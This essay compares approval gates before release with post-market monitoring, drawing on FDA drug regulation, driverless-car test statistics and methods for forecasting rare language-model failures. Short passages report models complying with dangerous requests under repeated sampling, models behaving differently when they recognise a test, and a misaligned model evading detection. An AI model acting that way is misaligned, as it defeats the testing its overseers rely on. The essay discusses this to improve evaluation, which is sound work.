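# Testing before release and monitoring after it: two models for governing fast-changing technologies

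## Testing before release and monitoring after it: the two models

Governments have two main ways of controlling the risks of a new technology. They can forbid its sale until it has passed tests, as most do with medicines and airliners. Or they can allow its use, keep testing and monitoring it, and correct faults as they appear, which is roughly how software security works. Most regimes combine the two, so their designers have to decide how much of the work to do before release and how much to do after.

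### Gates, monitoring and rules that change

An approval gate is a legal bar on selling or using a product until an authority, or a body it recognises, accepts the test evidence. New medicines in the United States have had to pass one since 1938. A new law that year let officials at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) block a drug's marketing or delay it by requiring more data, according to a history from the agency. On Microsoft's 2025 podcast series *AI Testing and Evaluation*, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter called the FDA a "veto player". Companies run the drug trials, but the agency controls entry to the market.

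An approval gate can generate experiments as well as keep products out. In *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, a 2025 case study of medicines, Benamouzig and Carpenter use the term "approval regulation" for a system that requires a minimum of experiments and in which the state can veto a product. A company cannot earn anything from a new molecule until a regulator authorises it, and according to them this underpins a vast worldwide system of experiments. Pre-deployment testing is a broader term that covers any testing before release, whether or not a release decision depends on it. For example, a software firm that tests a program for months and then ships it on the planned date has done pre-deployment testing without facing a gate.

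Post-market monitoring is the systematic collection of evidence about a product's safety and performance once people use it. The antidepressant nefazodone left the market after it was found to cause liver failure. The blog Slate Star Codex cites a rate of about one case per 300,000 patient-years, where a patient-year is one patient taking the drug for one year. At that rate, a trial that followed 3,000 people for a year would have had about a 1% chance of finding a case.

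Adaptive regulation means rules designed to be revised as evidence comes in, either on a set schedule or when a set trigger occurs. It is well suited to diagnostic devices whose software keeps learning after approval. Timo Minssen, a law professor at the University of Copenhagen, told Microsoft's podcast that evidence from use could move such a device into a higher risk category or, if the device became more precise, into a lower one. Minssen added that this requires someone to detect the changes and a regulator that can respond quickly. Monitoring alone is therefore not adaptive regulation, because a regulator can collect reports of harm for years without changing its rules.

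### False approvals and false rejections

A regulator that decides whether products can be released can make two kinds of error: a false approval, when the product does more harm than good, and a false rejection, which blocks or delays a product that does more good than harm. Carpenter and Ting, in *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (2007), treat these as the Type I and Type II errors of statistics, where the default is to keep a product off the market unless the evidence overturns it.

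With the same evidence, a stricter standard reduces false approvals but increases false rejections. Earlier research that Carpenter and Ting review found that requiring a series of steps before an agency's decision has the same effect, while having several independent reviewers work in parallel has the opposite effect. Better evidence can reduce both errors, but gathering it takes time, and delaying a good product does the same kind of harm as rejecting it.

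Carpenter and Ting's example of a false approval is the arthritis drug Vioxx. Merck withdrew it worldwide in September 2004, after a trial in patients with colon polyps found that heart attacks and strokes were twice as common in the group taking it as in the control group. David Graham, an epidemiologist at the FDA, suggested in a controversial memorandum that use of Vioxx in place of similar drugs had caused 27,000 to 55,000 deaths between 1999 and 2003. Their example of false rejection is beta-blockers, heart drugs that reached American patients late. William Wardell, a physician and critic of the agency, estimated that the delay to one of them, alprenolol, caused more than 10,000 American deaths a year. Carpenter and Ting call this estimate plausible, but they note that Wardell didn't use a rigorous statistical method and that they know of no later work confirming or refuting it.

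Counting the deaths caused by a drug's absence requires guessing who would have taken it and how they would have fared, so the estimate for the delayed drug is less certain than Graham's. That figure is also disputed, but it concerns people who took a known drug, and a trial had compared such people with a control group.

The same difference explains why the public notices false approvals more easily. Patients injured by a drug can often name it, but those who died for lack of one usually did not know it existed, and neither did their families. Companies seldom speak up for them. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Danger of Too Much Caution* attributes this silence to the FDA's discretion over a company's other products. It also quotes Alexander Schmidt, a former FDA commissioner, who could find no case in the agency's history of a congressional committee investigating its failure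 to approve a new drug, although Congress had held hearings to criticise approvals. Officials respond to this imbalance. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* includes a passage from a writer named Miller, who describes regulators deciding defensively because a mistaken approval made in good faith can wreck a career, while a mistaken delay rarely does.

Both pieces come from critics of the FDA, the first from a free-market advocacy group. They show that the incentive exists, but not how many good drugs it has kept from patients. Delays and false rejections can also become public issues when the patients they harm know about the drugs and can organise. During the AIDS epidemic, patients knew of experimental drugs and campaigned for quicker access, and *Unhealthy Pharmaceutical Regulation* cites several scholars who credit such patient groups with driving the changes in American drug regulation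 in the 1980s and 1990s.

Withdrawal rates are a poor guide to the balance between keeping out harmful drugs and approving good ones. Slate Star Codex puts withdrawals at about 1% of drugs and describes this as both an impressive record and a sign that the agency must be turning away many good drugs. But the rate covers only approved drugs, so it cannot show how many good ones never reached the market. A withdrawn drug may also have helped more people than it hurt before a better alternative came along.

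Errors also depend on who applies. Carpenter and Ting model a firm that gains *x*, the product's quality, if the regulator approves it, while the regulator gains *x* − *k*, where *k* is the regulator's greater caution. The firm starts with better information about *x* than the regulator. It can pay for experiments whose results everyone sees, submit the product, or give up. In equilibrium, the regulator's standard deters firms from submitting the worst products, but the regulator cannot screen out those just below the standard. The model also implies that after a short development period, false approvals are more likely among firms that can experiment cheaply, which tend to be large. After a long one, they are more likely among firms for which experiments are expensive. Carpenter and Ting found consistent support for their predictions about false approvals in 25 years of FDA decisions, though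 the data are observational. Changing the standard also changes which products firms submit, so regulatory designers cannot reliably predict the mix of future applications from past ones.

The amount of testing required before release is still changing. The FDA long interpreted American law as generally requiring two successful randomised trials of a new drug, but in 1997 Congress allowed it to accept one trial plus confirmatory evidence. In February 2026 the agency's commissioner and a senior colleague announced that one adequate trial would become the default, according to the consumer group Public Citizen. This change should bring good drugs to market sooner, but it is also likely to let more bad ones through unless other evidence makes up for the missing trial.

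### Microsoft's study of eight fields

Microsoft produced the broadest comparison of the two models. In December 2024 its Office of Responsible AI gathered independent experts from eight fields: civil aviation, cybersecurity, financial services (in practice, bank stress tests), genome editing, medical devices, nanoscience, nuclear energy and pharmaceuticals. Experts wrote a case study on each field, including Benamouzig and Carpenter's. Microsoft drew lessons from these studies in *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing*, published in June 2025, and in a white paper of the same title that August.

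Microsoft develops and sells AI, so it has a stake in how governments decide to test the technology. It has its own frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable level of their time. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* (2026) announced agreements with American and British government institutes to test these models. The company also acknowledges that its cross-domain research has helped shape its contributions to public policy debates. The study gathers expert judgement and does not measure or compare outcomes across the eight fields, such as injuries prevented or good products delayed. It is therefore useful for describing regimes but gives no basis for ranking them.

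Microsoft groups civil aviation, medical devices, nuclear energy and pharmaceuticals as fields with strict testing before deployment, which offers strong assurance of safety but can be expensive and slow to adapt. It contrasts them with cybersecurity and bank stress testing, where the frameworks are more adaptive and testers may work mainly to learn about risk, with enforcement secondary. "Adaptive" is used more loosely here than in the definition of adaptive regulation above. It means that test results are used flexibly, and the rules may have no schedule or trigger for revision.

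Genome editing and nanoscience fit neither model well, because a single technique has many uses with very different risks. Nanoparticles reach people by a different route in a construction material than in a medicine. In the opening episode of *AI Testing and Evaluation*, Amanda Craig Deckard, a policy director at Microsoft, described how the experts discussed how much risk is too much. She said those from fields like aviation reached clear answers much faster than those from genome editing and nanoscience, for whom the answer depended on the application.

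The company explains the contrast by how far the tested system depends on its surroundings. A bank's survival in a recession depends on unemployment and asset prices as well as its own books, and a computer network's security depends on what attackers try next. A test result from before release becomes outdated as those surroundings change, so it makes sense to repeat the test and use the result as information.

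This is reasonable, but medicines do not fit it neatly. Microsoft counts them among the fields where such dependence matters, yet they face some of the strictest requirements before release. History seems to account for part of the pattern. By the company's account, strict regimes often arose after well-documented failures, and standards and institutions then developed around them over decades. Eight cases are too few to separate the two explanations, and the selection was not neutral, since the organisers added some fields at the request of people who had discussed an earlier study.

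The most practical part of the study is a set of three questions that Craig Deckard put in the closing episode of *AI Testing and Evaluation*:

- What is the test used for? It may decide whether a product can enter the market, or it may inform the people who manage its risks.
- When does it happen, and does the regime put more weight on testing before deployment or on testing and monitoring afterwards?
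- How rigid is the regime? It may prescribe the same tests for everything in a class, or let testers fit them to the use.

Examiners can use a test after release to enforce standards as well as to learn. Bank stress tests apply to banks already in business, yet, as Kathryn Judge explains in the case study on them, a bank that does badly usually has to build up its capital by holding back dividends or share repurchases.

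The experts agreed that early design choices are hard to scale back or undo. Stewart Baker, who wrote the cybersecurity case, spoke of the "DNA" of the historical moment in which people make them. Medicines and software have developed in opposite directions. Drug regulators rely mainly on testing before release. Craig Deckard reported in the same episode that required follow-up studies do not always happen, partly because the incentives favor market entry and partly because regulators have limited staff and money. Software mostly had no such check before release, and Deckard suggested that this is perhaps why its makers came to rely on outsiders to find and report flaws. Baker judges sixty years of security standards and testing "at best a partial success".

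### The Collingridge dilemma

The choice between the models arises from a problem that the British scholar David Collingridge called the "dilemma of control" in *The social control of technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can still change its course easily, but they cannot foresee its effects on society. By the time they can see those effects, the technology is too deeply embedded in social and economic life to change easily. *Social Control of Technological Risks* adds a political mechanism, in which groups with an interest in keeping the technology form around it and resist control. For example, once a city has built its suburbs around the car, planners can measure the traffic in detail but have few easy ways to reduce it.

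*Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty* argues that this is not a true dilemma, and there is at least one good reason to doubt the starkest version of it. Regulators gain knowledge and lose control gradually, so there may be a period in which they have enough of both. Much of regulatory design can be read as an attempt to lengthen that period.

An approval gate holds the product back while the maker finds out more about it. This works best for effects that a trial can reveal, such as a common side effect, and much less well for effects that appear only when millions of people have changed their habits around a product. Monitoring can detect these later effects, but somebody must still have the power to act on the findings. Adaptive regulation secures that power before there are many users and investors to object. Collingridge similarly put more faith in decisions that people could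 correct afterwards than in better forecasts.

The dilemma applies to regulatory regimes as well as technologies. Legislators set up a regime when they know least about what it will have to handle, and the experts in Microsoft's study found that such choices last.

### Dividing the effort

Existing regimes mix the two models. Medical devices go through bench tests and clinical studies before sale and further testing afterwards. The FDA approves some medicines on a surrogate endpoint, a quick measure, such as tumour size, used in place of the outcome that matters, such as survival. On Microsoft's podcast, Carpenter was open to more approvals of this kind but said they create a need for follow-up after approval.

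Craig Deckard also wanted both kinds of work, but conceded in Microsoft's closing episode that emphasizing them equally would be very difficult with finite resources. An agency with a hundred scientists has to decide how many of them read applications and how many look for harm among users. That decision should depend on whether a trial of realistic size could detect the harm that matters and whether anyone could reverse it once it had begun. Most of the effort belongs before release if a fault could kill hundreds of people the first time it appears, but more of it belongs afterwards if the fault is easy to repair and appears only in contact with real users.

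A designer of a regulatory regime can start with what tests before release can and cannot show, because an approval decision is only as good as the evidence behind it. The next steps are to run the approval process, for which medicines are the fullest example, and to handle products that change after approval, as devices and aircraft do. The designer then needs ways to find harm among users of medicines and vehicles, to learn from repeated tests as bank supervisors do, and to test and repair systems in use, as in cybersecurity. The regime also needs rules for acting on new evidence, from a restriction to a full withdrawal. The designer can then weigh the harm the regime prevents against the innovation it delays, and finally ask how much of this applies to frontier AI models.

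## What tests before release can and cannot show

The first step in designing a testing regime is to list the harms that matter and work out which of them a test could detect. For harms that occur at random, detection depends mainly on how frequent they are and how many trials the tester can run. A trial is one chance for the harm to happen, such as one patient treated, one mile driven or one prompt answered by an AI model.

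### The rule of three

Suppose a tester runs *n* trials and sees no failure. The failure rate may be zero, or it may be low enough for the tester to have missed it by luck. If each trial fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result is the one at which a clean result would occur only 5% of the time:

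(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. This result is called the rule of three, and it means that after *n* trials without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most about 3/*n*. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

The Canadian statistician Hanley set out the rule for doctors in 1983. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, explained it again for surgeons, some of whom were reporting keyhole operations with no deaths or even no complications. They applied it to published series of appendix and gallbladder removals in which no patient had died or lost a limb through injury to a major blood vessel. The upper bound on the risk of such an injury ranged from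 0.4% to 12%, depending on the series. Twenty-five operations without such an injury would give the higher figure, so a surgeon with that record has shown almost nothing about the risk of this complication.

The same arithmetic shows how large a test must be. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects 1 person in 10,000, a drug company must treat about 30,000 people. In a trial of 3,000 people, the chance of seeing no cases is 0.9999^3,000, or 74%, so the side effect has only a 26% chance of appearing at all. If it doesn't appear, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1 in 1,000, ten times the true rate. If ten million people later used the drug, about 1,000 would have the side effect. Some vaccine side effects are even rarer than 1 in 10,000.

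A trial can record a harm without showing that the drug caused it. If 1 in 1,000 patients would have a heart attack during the trial anyway and the drug doubles that risk, the trial needs about 23,500 people in each of two groups, by a standard calculation, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A condition that almost nobody develops without the drug is much easier to trace to it, because a handful of cases is enough to raise suspicion.

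Drug regulators accept these limits openly. The International Conference on Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators and companies in Europe, Japan and the United States agree common standards, set out the usual numbers in *Population Exposure* (1995). For drugs taken long term for conditions that are not life-threatening, it anticipated about 1,500 people treated before approval, with 300 to 600 followed for six months and 100 for a year. By the rule of three, if none of those 100 has a serious reaction, the true one-year rate is probably no higher than 3%. ICH did not expect trials to characterise harms that affect fewer than 1 patient in 1,000. It wanted more people treated before approval when a drug's benefit was small or uncertain, or when most users would be healthy. Japan accepted as few as 500 people at the time because it required surveillance after launch.

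The same bound is less reassuring for AI systems because they can be used so often. If a system passes 10,000 test prompts without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 3 in 10,000. At 100 million uses a day, that rate would produce 30,000 failures a day. The true number may be far lower, or zero, but the test cannot rule out 30,000. To lower the bound to one expected failure a day, the developer would need the system to pass 300 million test prompts without a failure.

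The rule also assumes that the tester would notice every failure. When a study reports "zero events", *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to combining medical studies, recommends checking how thoroughly and for how long the investigators looked. If an automated checker catches only half of a model's failures, the upper bound doubles. The trials must also be independent, so 10,000 slight variations on one prompt provide much less evidence than 10,000 separate prompts.

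### How far a driverless car must drive

Road deaths are so rare per mile that, by this arithmetic, driverless cars would need a very large number of test miles. In *Driving to safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) of the RAND Corporation calculated how many it would take to show that such cars are safe. They used the 2013 record of American drivers as their benchmark, which was 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by the death rate gives 275 million miles. The cars would have to cover that distance without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they are no deadlier than human drivers.

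In practice a large fleet would have some fatal crashes, and showing that it is safer than people takes far more driving. If human drivers have a death rate of λ₀ per mile and the cars have a lower rate λ₁, the miles needed are:

*n* = λ₁ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (λ₀ − λ₁))²

The figure 1.645 allows at most a 5% risk of declaring the cars safer when they are not, and 0.842 allows at most a 20% risk of missing a real improvement. These errors are the statistical counterparts of false approval and false rejection. If the cars cut deaths by 20%, the formula gives about 11 billion miles. Over that distance they would kill about 99 people and human drivers would have killed about 124, so the proof would depend on a difference of about 25 deaths. Because the formula divides by the square of the gap between the two rates, demonstrating a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles.

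Kalra and Paddock also ran the calculations for injuries and crashes, which are much more common. The table gives the miles needed in each case at 95% confidence.

| What the test must show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than that of human drivers, if no failure occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The cars' own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
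| Rate 20% lower than that of human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting it | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 500 years to cover 11 billion miles. That was a generous assumption in 2016, when Google had 55 test cars and had driven 1.3 million miles. A company with 10,000 cars could cover the same distance in about five years. But few companies would build such a large fleet before they could sell rides in it, and Google's project, now called Waymo, has since driven many more miles, most of them while carrying passengers.

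Some other assumptions make the task look easier than it is. Kalra and Paddock treated the human death rate as known and fixed, although it had fallen from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994. Drivers also fail to report many injuries and crashes. Accounting for either problem would increase the number of test miles needed. The benchmark covers all American traffic, including motorcycles, so it suits only a car that can drive anywhere. A service confined to dry suburban streets should be compared with human drivers on those streets.

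A government could reduce the test distance required if it were willing to admit cars that it expected to be better than human drivers but that might be slightly worse. It could then use a non-inferiority test, which only has to show that the cars are not worse than human drivers by more than an agreed margin. Even so, Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before release. They recommended adding methods such as simulation and staged scenarios, but expected some uncertainty to remain. They therefore called for adaptive regulation, in which pilot studies produce evidence and regulators act on it at scheduled reviews.

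### Forecasting rare failures of language models

A test that records only a pass or a fail for each prompt discards useful information. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model can refuse the same dangerous request a thousand times and then comply. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used this randomness to forecast failures that had not yet appeared in testing. Most of the team worked at Anthropic, whose Claude models they tested.

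The team estimated an "elicitation probability" for each test prompt, the chance that the model's answer would show the unwanted behaviour, and then concentrated on the riskiest prompts. Comparing the top 1% with the top 0.1% of a 1,000-prompt sample shows how quickly the highest probability rises as the number of prompts grows. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies events such as the highest flood in a century, gives reason to expect this rise to follow a regular pattern.

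To find the pattern, Jones and colleagues converted each probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), which rises as *p* rises. Let *Q*(*n*) be the score that only one prompt in *n* exceeds. For large *n*, a plot of *Q*(*n*) against the logarithm of *n* should be close to a straight line. They fitted a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extended it to much larger numbers of prompts.

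The main experiments used requests for help making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When the team used 900 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% did. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the prompts instead of just the riskiest. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they make a model look safer than it is.

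Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which takes little computation but misses other wordings of the same information. In a smaller and more realistic test, the team sampled full answers and checked them for a key term. In 75% of cases, they correctly forecast whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

The method can also show how small risks add up. If each of 10,000 prompts has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one such answer is 63%, although no single prompt looks dangerous.

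A factor of ten is a wide margin for a release decision, since a forecast of 1% could mean anything from 0.1% to 10%. The line depends on ten points, so a different sample of prompts can move it. Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts only up to about 1,000 times the size of the test, but people send deployed models billions of prompts a day. They also drew the test prompts and the later prompts from the same source, so the results do not show how well the forecasts would hold if users changed their habits or attackers adapted to the model.

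Estimating the probabilities takes many samples when harmful answers are rare. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) reduced the number needed by using importance sampling. They altered a model to make it less safe, collected its harmful answers, and weighted each one by how likely the original model was to give it compared with the altered one. Their estimates matched those from ordinary repeated sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method requires access to the model's weights, which outside testers often lack, and the team tried it only on fairly small models and single exchanges.

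Angell and colleagues also found that testing a request only once can miss harmful answers. One model gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of harmful requests when asked once, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when asked each 10,000 times. Innocent rewording of a request could change the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so a developer who tests one wording learns little about how the model will respond to users' own wordings.

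### Failures that larger samples do not cure

All these calculations assume that the test resembles real use. Where it does not, extra trials only measure the wrong rate more precisely.

Patients who volunteer for drug trials often differ from those who later take the drug. Hammad, Davis and Afsar (2024), in *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, note that volunteers may be unusually health-conscious, or may have advanced disease or have failed other treatments. A drug's effects can also vary with age, sex or genetics, and a trial-wide average can hide a harm concentrated in one group. If a trial enrols nobody over 80, adding younger participants will not reveal a harm confined to people over 80. The FDA warns in its *Guidance for Industry* that soon after launch, a drug may reach a much larger population than it did in trials, and in different settings.

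Patients also take drugs in combination. Hammad and colleagues point out that some medicines can make contraceptives less effective by speeding up the breakdown of their hormones. A company can test the combinations it suspects, but 100 common drugs form 4,950 pairs. AI developers face a similar problem when they connect a model to databases, other models and automated decisions. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) write in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* that failures can come from the way a system collects data or from the links between its parts. Testing the model alone would miss these failures.

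A test can detect slow harms only if it runs long enough, however many people take part. A trial that follows 3,000 people for one year produces as many patient-years as one that follows 300 people for ten, but only the second could reveal a cancer that takes eight years to develop. ICH called for larger or longer studies when animal data or experience with related drugs suggested a late harm, but this helps only when someone already has a reason to look for it. AI systems can also cause harm that accumulates as people use them. Vadlamani and colleagues cite feedback loops in which people and AI systems reinforce each other's biases, which a tester would miss by grading a single answer to a prompt.

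The rule of three also fails for misuse, because attackers search for failures instead of meeting them at random. Ordinary users might almost never hit on a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards, but once one person finds and publishes it, anyone can use it. Designers also have to guess what people will try, and they can guess wrong, as Microsoft did in 2016 when users provoked its chatbot Tay into posting abuse. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) judge methods for anticipating misuse to be immature, particularly for frontier AI models, whose abilities depend on how users prompt them and which tools the models can use. They add that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

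Even a perfect test can become out of date when the product changes. If a company updates its driving software ten times in the course of 275 million miles, no single version has driven all those miles. The company can count the earlier miles only if it can show that the updates did not add risk, and Kalra and Paddock estimated that verifying each improvement statistically would take many millions of miles. The product's surroundings also change. Even if the developer alters nothing, a model trained on last year's data may perform worse as the data it receives become less like its training data.

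Finally, a product may perform differently because it is being tested. Vadlamani and colleagues mention the scandal over Volkswagen's diesel cars, which carried software that detected an emissions test and cut pollution while it lasted. AI models can also behave differently when they recognise a test, and Angell and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable misaligned model could do harm in ways that evade detection.

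A designer can reduce some of these gaps before release, for example by enrolling older patients or paying people to attack a model. Such measures help with the gaps someone has thought of, and a pilot with real users can uncover some of the others. Both cost money, so it makes sense to ask which gap each proposed test would close.

### What tests before release do well

Tests before release are most reliable for failures that are common, appear quickly and are too severe to overlook. If a side effect affects 1 patient in 100 within a few weeks, the chance of no cases in a trial of 1,500 people is less than one in a million. Many drug reactions fit this description. ICH found that most adverse reactions first occur, and are most frequent, in the first few months of treatment. For cars, a serious test programme could reach the figures in the table's crash column, but not those in its deaths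 column. If a fleet crashed twice as often as human drivers, testing would reveal it within a few million miles.

The other great strength of testing before release is the randomised comparison. When researchers assign people at random to a drug or a placebo, the two groups tend to be alike in age, illness and habits, and in traits that nobody measured. A difference in outcomes is then probably due to the drug. The placebo group also shows how often the condition occurs without treatment. ICH pointed out that a comparison with another active drug cannot show this directly, and that a study with no comparison group makes it harder still to tell what the drug caused.

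Randomisation can fail. Hammad and colleagues explain that small trials can produce unequal groups by chance, and that equal groups can become unequal if more people drop out of one than the other. A distinctive side effect can reveal who is taking the drug, and doctors may then watch those patients more closely and record more problems. But these faults are usually easier to find and correct than those that arise when doctors and patients choose the treatment.

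Doctors often prescribe insulin at a later stage of diabetes, when the risk of a heart attack is already higher, so people on insulin may have more heart attacks than other people with diabetes even if the insulin causes none of them. Researchers can adjust for how severe the diabetes is if someone recorded it accurately, but they cannot adjust for differences they don't know about.

Requiring approval before release makes a fair comparison easier, because people outside the trial generally cannot get the product. Once it is on sale, fewer patients will agree to be assigned at random to a group that might not receive it, and if everyone adopts it, there is nobody left to compare them with. Randomised trials are still sometimes possible after release. Vioxx was already on the market when one revealed its risk to the heart. Software makers can release a new version to a randomly chosen half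 of their users first, but the comparison lasts only until the other half gets it.

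## Running an approval gate: medicines

The United States has built its approval gate for medicines around the randomised comparison.

### How two disasters shaped the law

In 1937 an American company sold a liquid form of an antibacterial drug without testing whether the solvent, diethylene glycol, was safe to drink. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The next year Congress passed a law requiring companies to send the FDA evidence of safety before selling a new drug. If the agency raised no objection within 60 days, the company could sell the drug.

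Thalidomide, a sedative sold in Europe from the late 1950s, caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, had delayed the American application by asking for more safety data, but some American doctors gave the drug to patients experimentally. As a result, 17 babies were born with defects, according to Truth on the Market's *A Brief History of the US Drug Approval Process* (2023). In 1962 Congress required companies to prove that a drug is effective as well as safe. It also ended the automatic approval of drugs the FDA had not objected to, so the agency must now explicitly approve each drug.

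The 1962 law's requirement to prove that a drug works would not have stopped thalidomide, whose problem was safety. Truth on the Market adds that larger or tighter trials would not have found the birth defects either. The libertarian Cato Institute (2024) says it knows of no published study showing that drugs are safer now than in the thalidomide era. That is a fair challenge to anyone who credits the law with safer drugs, but the lack of a study does not show that the law failed. The law mainly added a test of whether drugs work, and comparing safety records would miss any benefit from keeping ineffective drugs off the market.

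### From the first human dose to a decision

A company starts with laboratory and animal tests. It then sends the results to the FDA with a plan for the first human trial, and may begin the trial after 30 days unless the agency objects. An ethics committee must also approve the plan. Human trials usually have three phases.

The trial sizes and lengths below are the FDA's usual figures. The industry group BIO and the data company Informa calculated the success rates from drug programmes between 2006 and 2015.

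| Stage | Typical size | Typical length | Main purpose | Share that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 20 to 100 people, usually healthy | Several months | Look for toxic effects and find a tolerable dose | 63% |
| Phase 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | Look for early signs of benefit and learn more about safety and dose | 31% |
| Phase 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years | Measure the benefit against a comparison group and record side effects | 58% |
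| Application | All the evidence so far | About 10 to 12 months | Decide whether the benefits outweigh the risks | 85% |

Multiplying the four rates shows that a drug entering Phase 1 has about a one in ten chance of reaching the market. Scrip's *Which Are The Toughest Diseases Area To Achieve Clinical Success In?* reported the same figure from the same analysis. The chance has since fallen. In Vivo's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* puts it at 6.7% for the decade to 2023, based on nearly 11,000 programmes, down from 7.9% three years earlier.

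Most of these failures happen before the FDA has a finished application to review. Companies usually abandon a drug after disappointing trial results because they know the agency would probably refuse it or doctors would not prescribe it. The high success rate at the last stage therefore does not show that the agency approves almost anything.

To apply for approval, a company submits its trial data, manufacturing details and proposed label. The review normally takes 10 to 12 months, according to American Action Forum's *Assessing the FDA’s Commissioner’s National Priority Voucher Program*, though the FDA has long had a faster track for drugs that could greatly improve treatment. The agency can approve the drug, or refuse and list what is missing.

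Approval covers a particular use, dose and way of taking the drug. Carpenter explained to Microsoft that trials have to show how the benefit changes with the dose, including the dose above which more adds little. A company that wants to market the drug for a second disease needs more evidence and another approval. Doctors may still prescribe it for that disease in the meantime, so approval restricts what companies sell and advertise more tightly than what patients take.

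### What the regulator has to specify

A legal duty to run trials would achieve little if companies could choose any trial they liked. The FDA therefore has to set standards for the comparison, the outcome, the risk of error and the conduct of the trial. It describes its current approach in *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft guide for companies.

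The comparison has to separate the drug's effect from natural recovery, the placebo effect and biased observation. If patients randomly assigned to the drug do better than those assigned to a placebo or another drug, that is generally strong evidence that it works. Showing only that a new drug is no worse than an existing one is less reliable, because both drugs could have worked in that trial or neither could have. The FDA sometimes accepts a comparison with patients outside the trial. It wants the course of the disease to be well understood, the two groups to be very similar, and the effect to be so large that bias is unlikely to explain all of it. A drug that shrinks tumours that never shrink without treatment might qualify.

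The FDA prefers outcomes that measure how patients feel, function or survive. The effect must be large enough to matter to patients, since a very large trial can detect a difference too small for any of them to notice. The company must commit to a main outcome and a method of analysis before the trial ends. Otherwise it could measure twenty things, find one that improved by chance and present it as the goal.

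Under the usual error rate, a drug that does nothing has a 2.5% chance of appearing to work. The share of useless drugs among those that pass can be much higher, because it also depends on how many of the tested drugs work. Suppose that companies test 1,000 drugs, of which 100 work, in trials with a 90% chance of detecting a real effect. The trials will pass 90 of the drugs that work and about 22 of the 900 that don't, so about one in five of the drugs that pass will be useless. If 500 of the 1,000 worked, the share would be less than 3%. For this reason, the FDA may set a stricter threshold when earlier evidence gives little reason to expect a drug to work.

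Companies pay for the trials they run and often use contractors. The agency checks the work by sending inspectors to some of the trial sites and having its statisticians reanalyse the patient data. These checks matter because poor conduct can ruin a well-designed trial. The FDA gives the example of a placebo trial whose main outcome is how far patients walk in six minutes. If the drug's side effects reveal who is taking it, those patients may try harder.

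### Carpenter's case for the veto

Carpenter makes two arguments for this system. The first is that companies run rigorous trials because the FDA can refuse to approve their drugs. A large randomised trial is expensive and can end a product's prospects, so a company that could sell without one would have good reason not to run it. Carpenter told Microsoft that without the FDA's veto there would be fewer randomised trials, and probably weaker evidence about which drugs work.

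The other argument is that trials give patients and doctors a reason to trust a drug. They cannot easily judge one by trying it, because people often recover anyway or get worse despite good treatment. Carpenter believes that the usual debate about speed and safety neglects this. Carpenter accepts that a market would exist without regulation, but expects that people would know much less about the drugs and trust them less.

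American dietary supplements offer a rough test of both claims. Their makers do not have to prove that a supplement works before selling it, and they seldom run large randomised trials, which fits the argument about the veto. But Americans spend tens of billions of dollars a year on supplements, so people can evidently trust a product without good evidence. Carpenter's second argument is therefore stronger as a claim that approval makes confidence *deserved*. This matters most for expensive or dangerous treatments, which patients and insurers have more reason to question than vitamins.

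Some critics would prefer the agency to certify good drugs and leave people free to buy others. *Daniel Carpenter on Smart Regulation* (2021), an interview on the podcast Conversations with Tyler, discusses the drawbacks of this "Good Housekeeping" model, named after a magazine's seal of approval. If the argument about the veto is right, one drawback is that companies would pay for a trial only when they expected the seal to raise sales by more than the cost of the trial. They would have least reason to test a drug that was already selling well.

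The agency also shapes how people understand the field, beyond its individual decisions. *How The FDA Remade Drug Development*, by learninghealthadam, a former FDA employee, takes this "conceptual power" to be the central insight of Carpenter's history of the agency. For example, investors value young drug companies partly by which of the three phases their products have reached, and researchers around the world plan their work in the same phases.

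### What the gate costs

Trials are expensive for companies and make patients wait longer for new medicines. According to Scrip, the industry spends more than a third of its research budget on Phase 3, where 42% of programmes fail. IQVIA (2026), a company that runs trials and analyses health data, reports that the time from first trial to market grew in 2025, matching the longest of the past decade, while success rates held steady. Regulation only partly explains such delays, since companies can also be slow to recruit patients or raise money.

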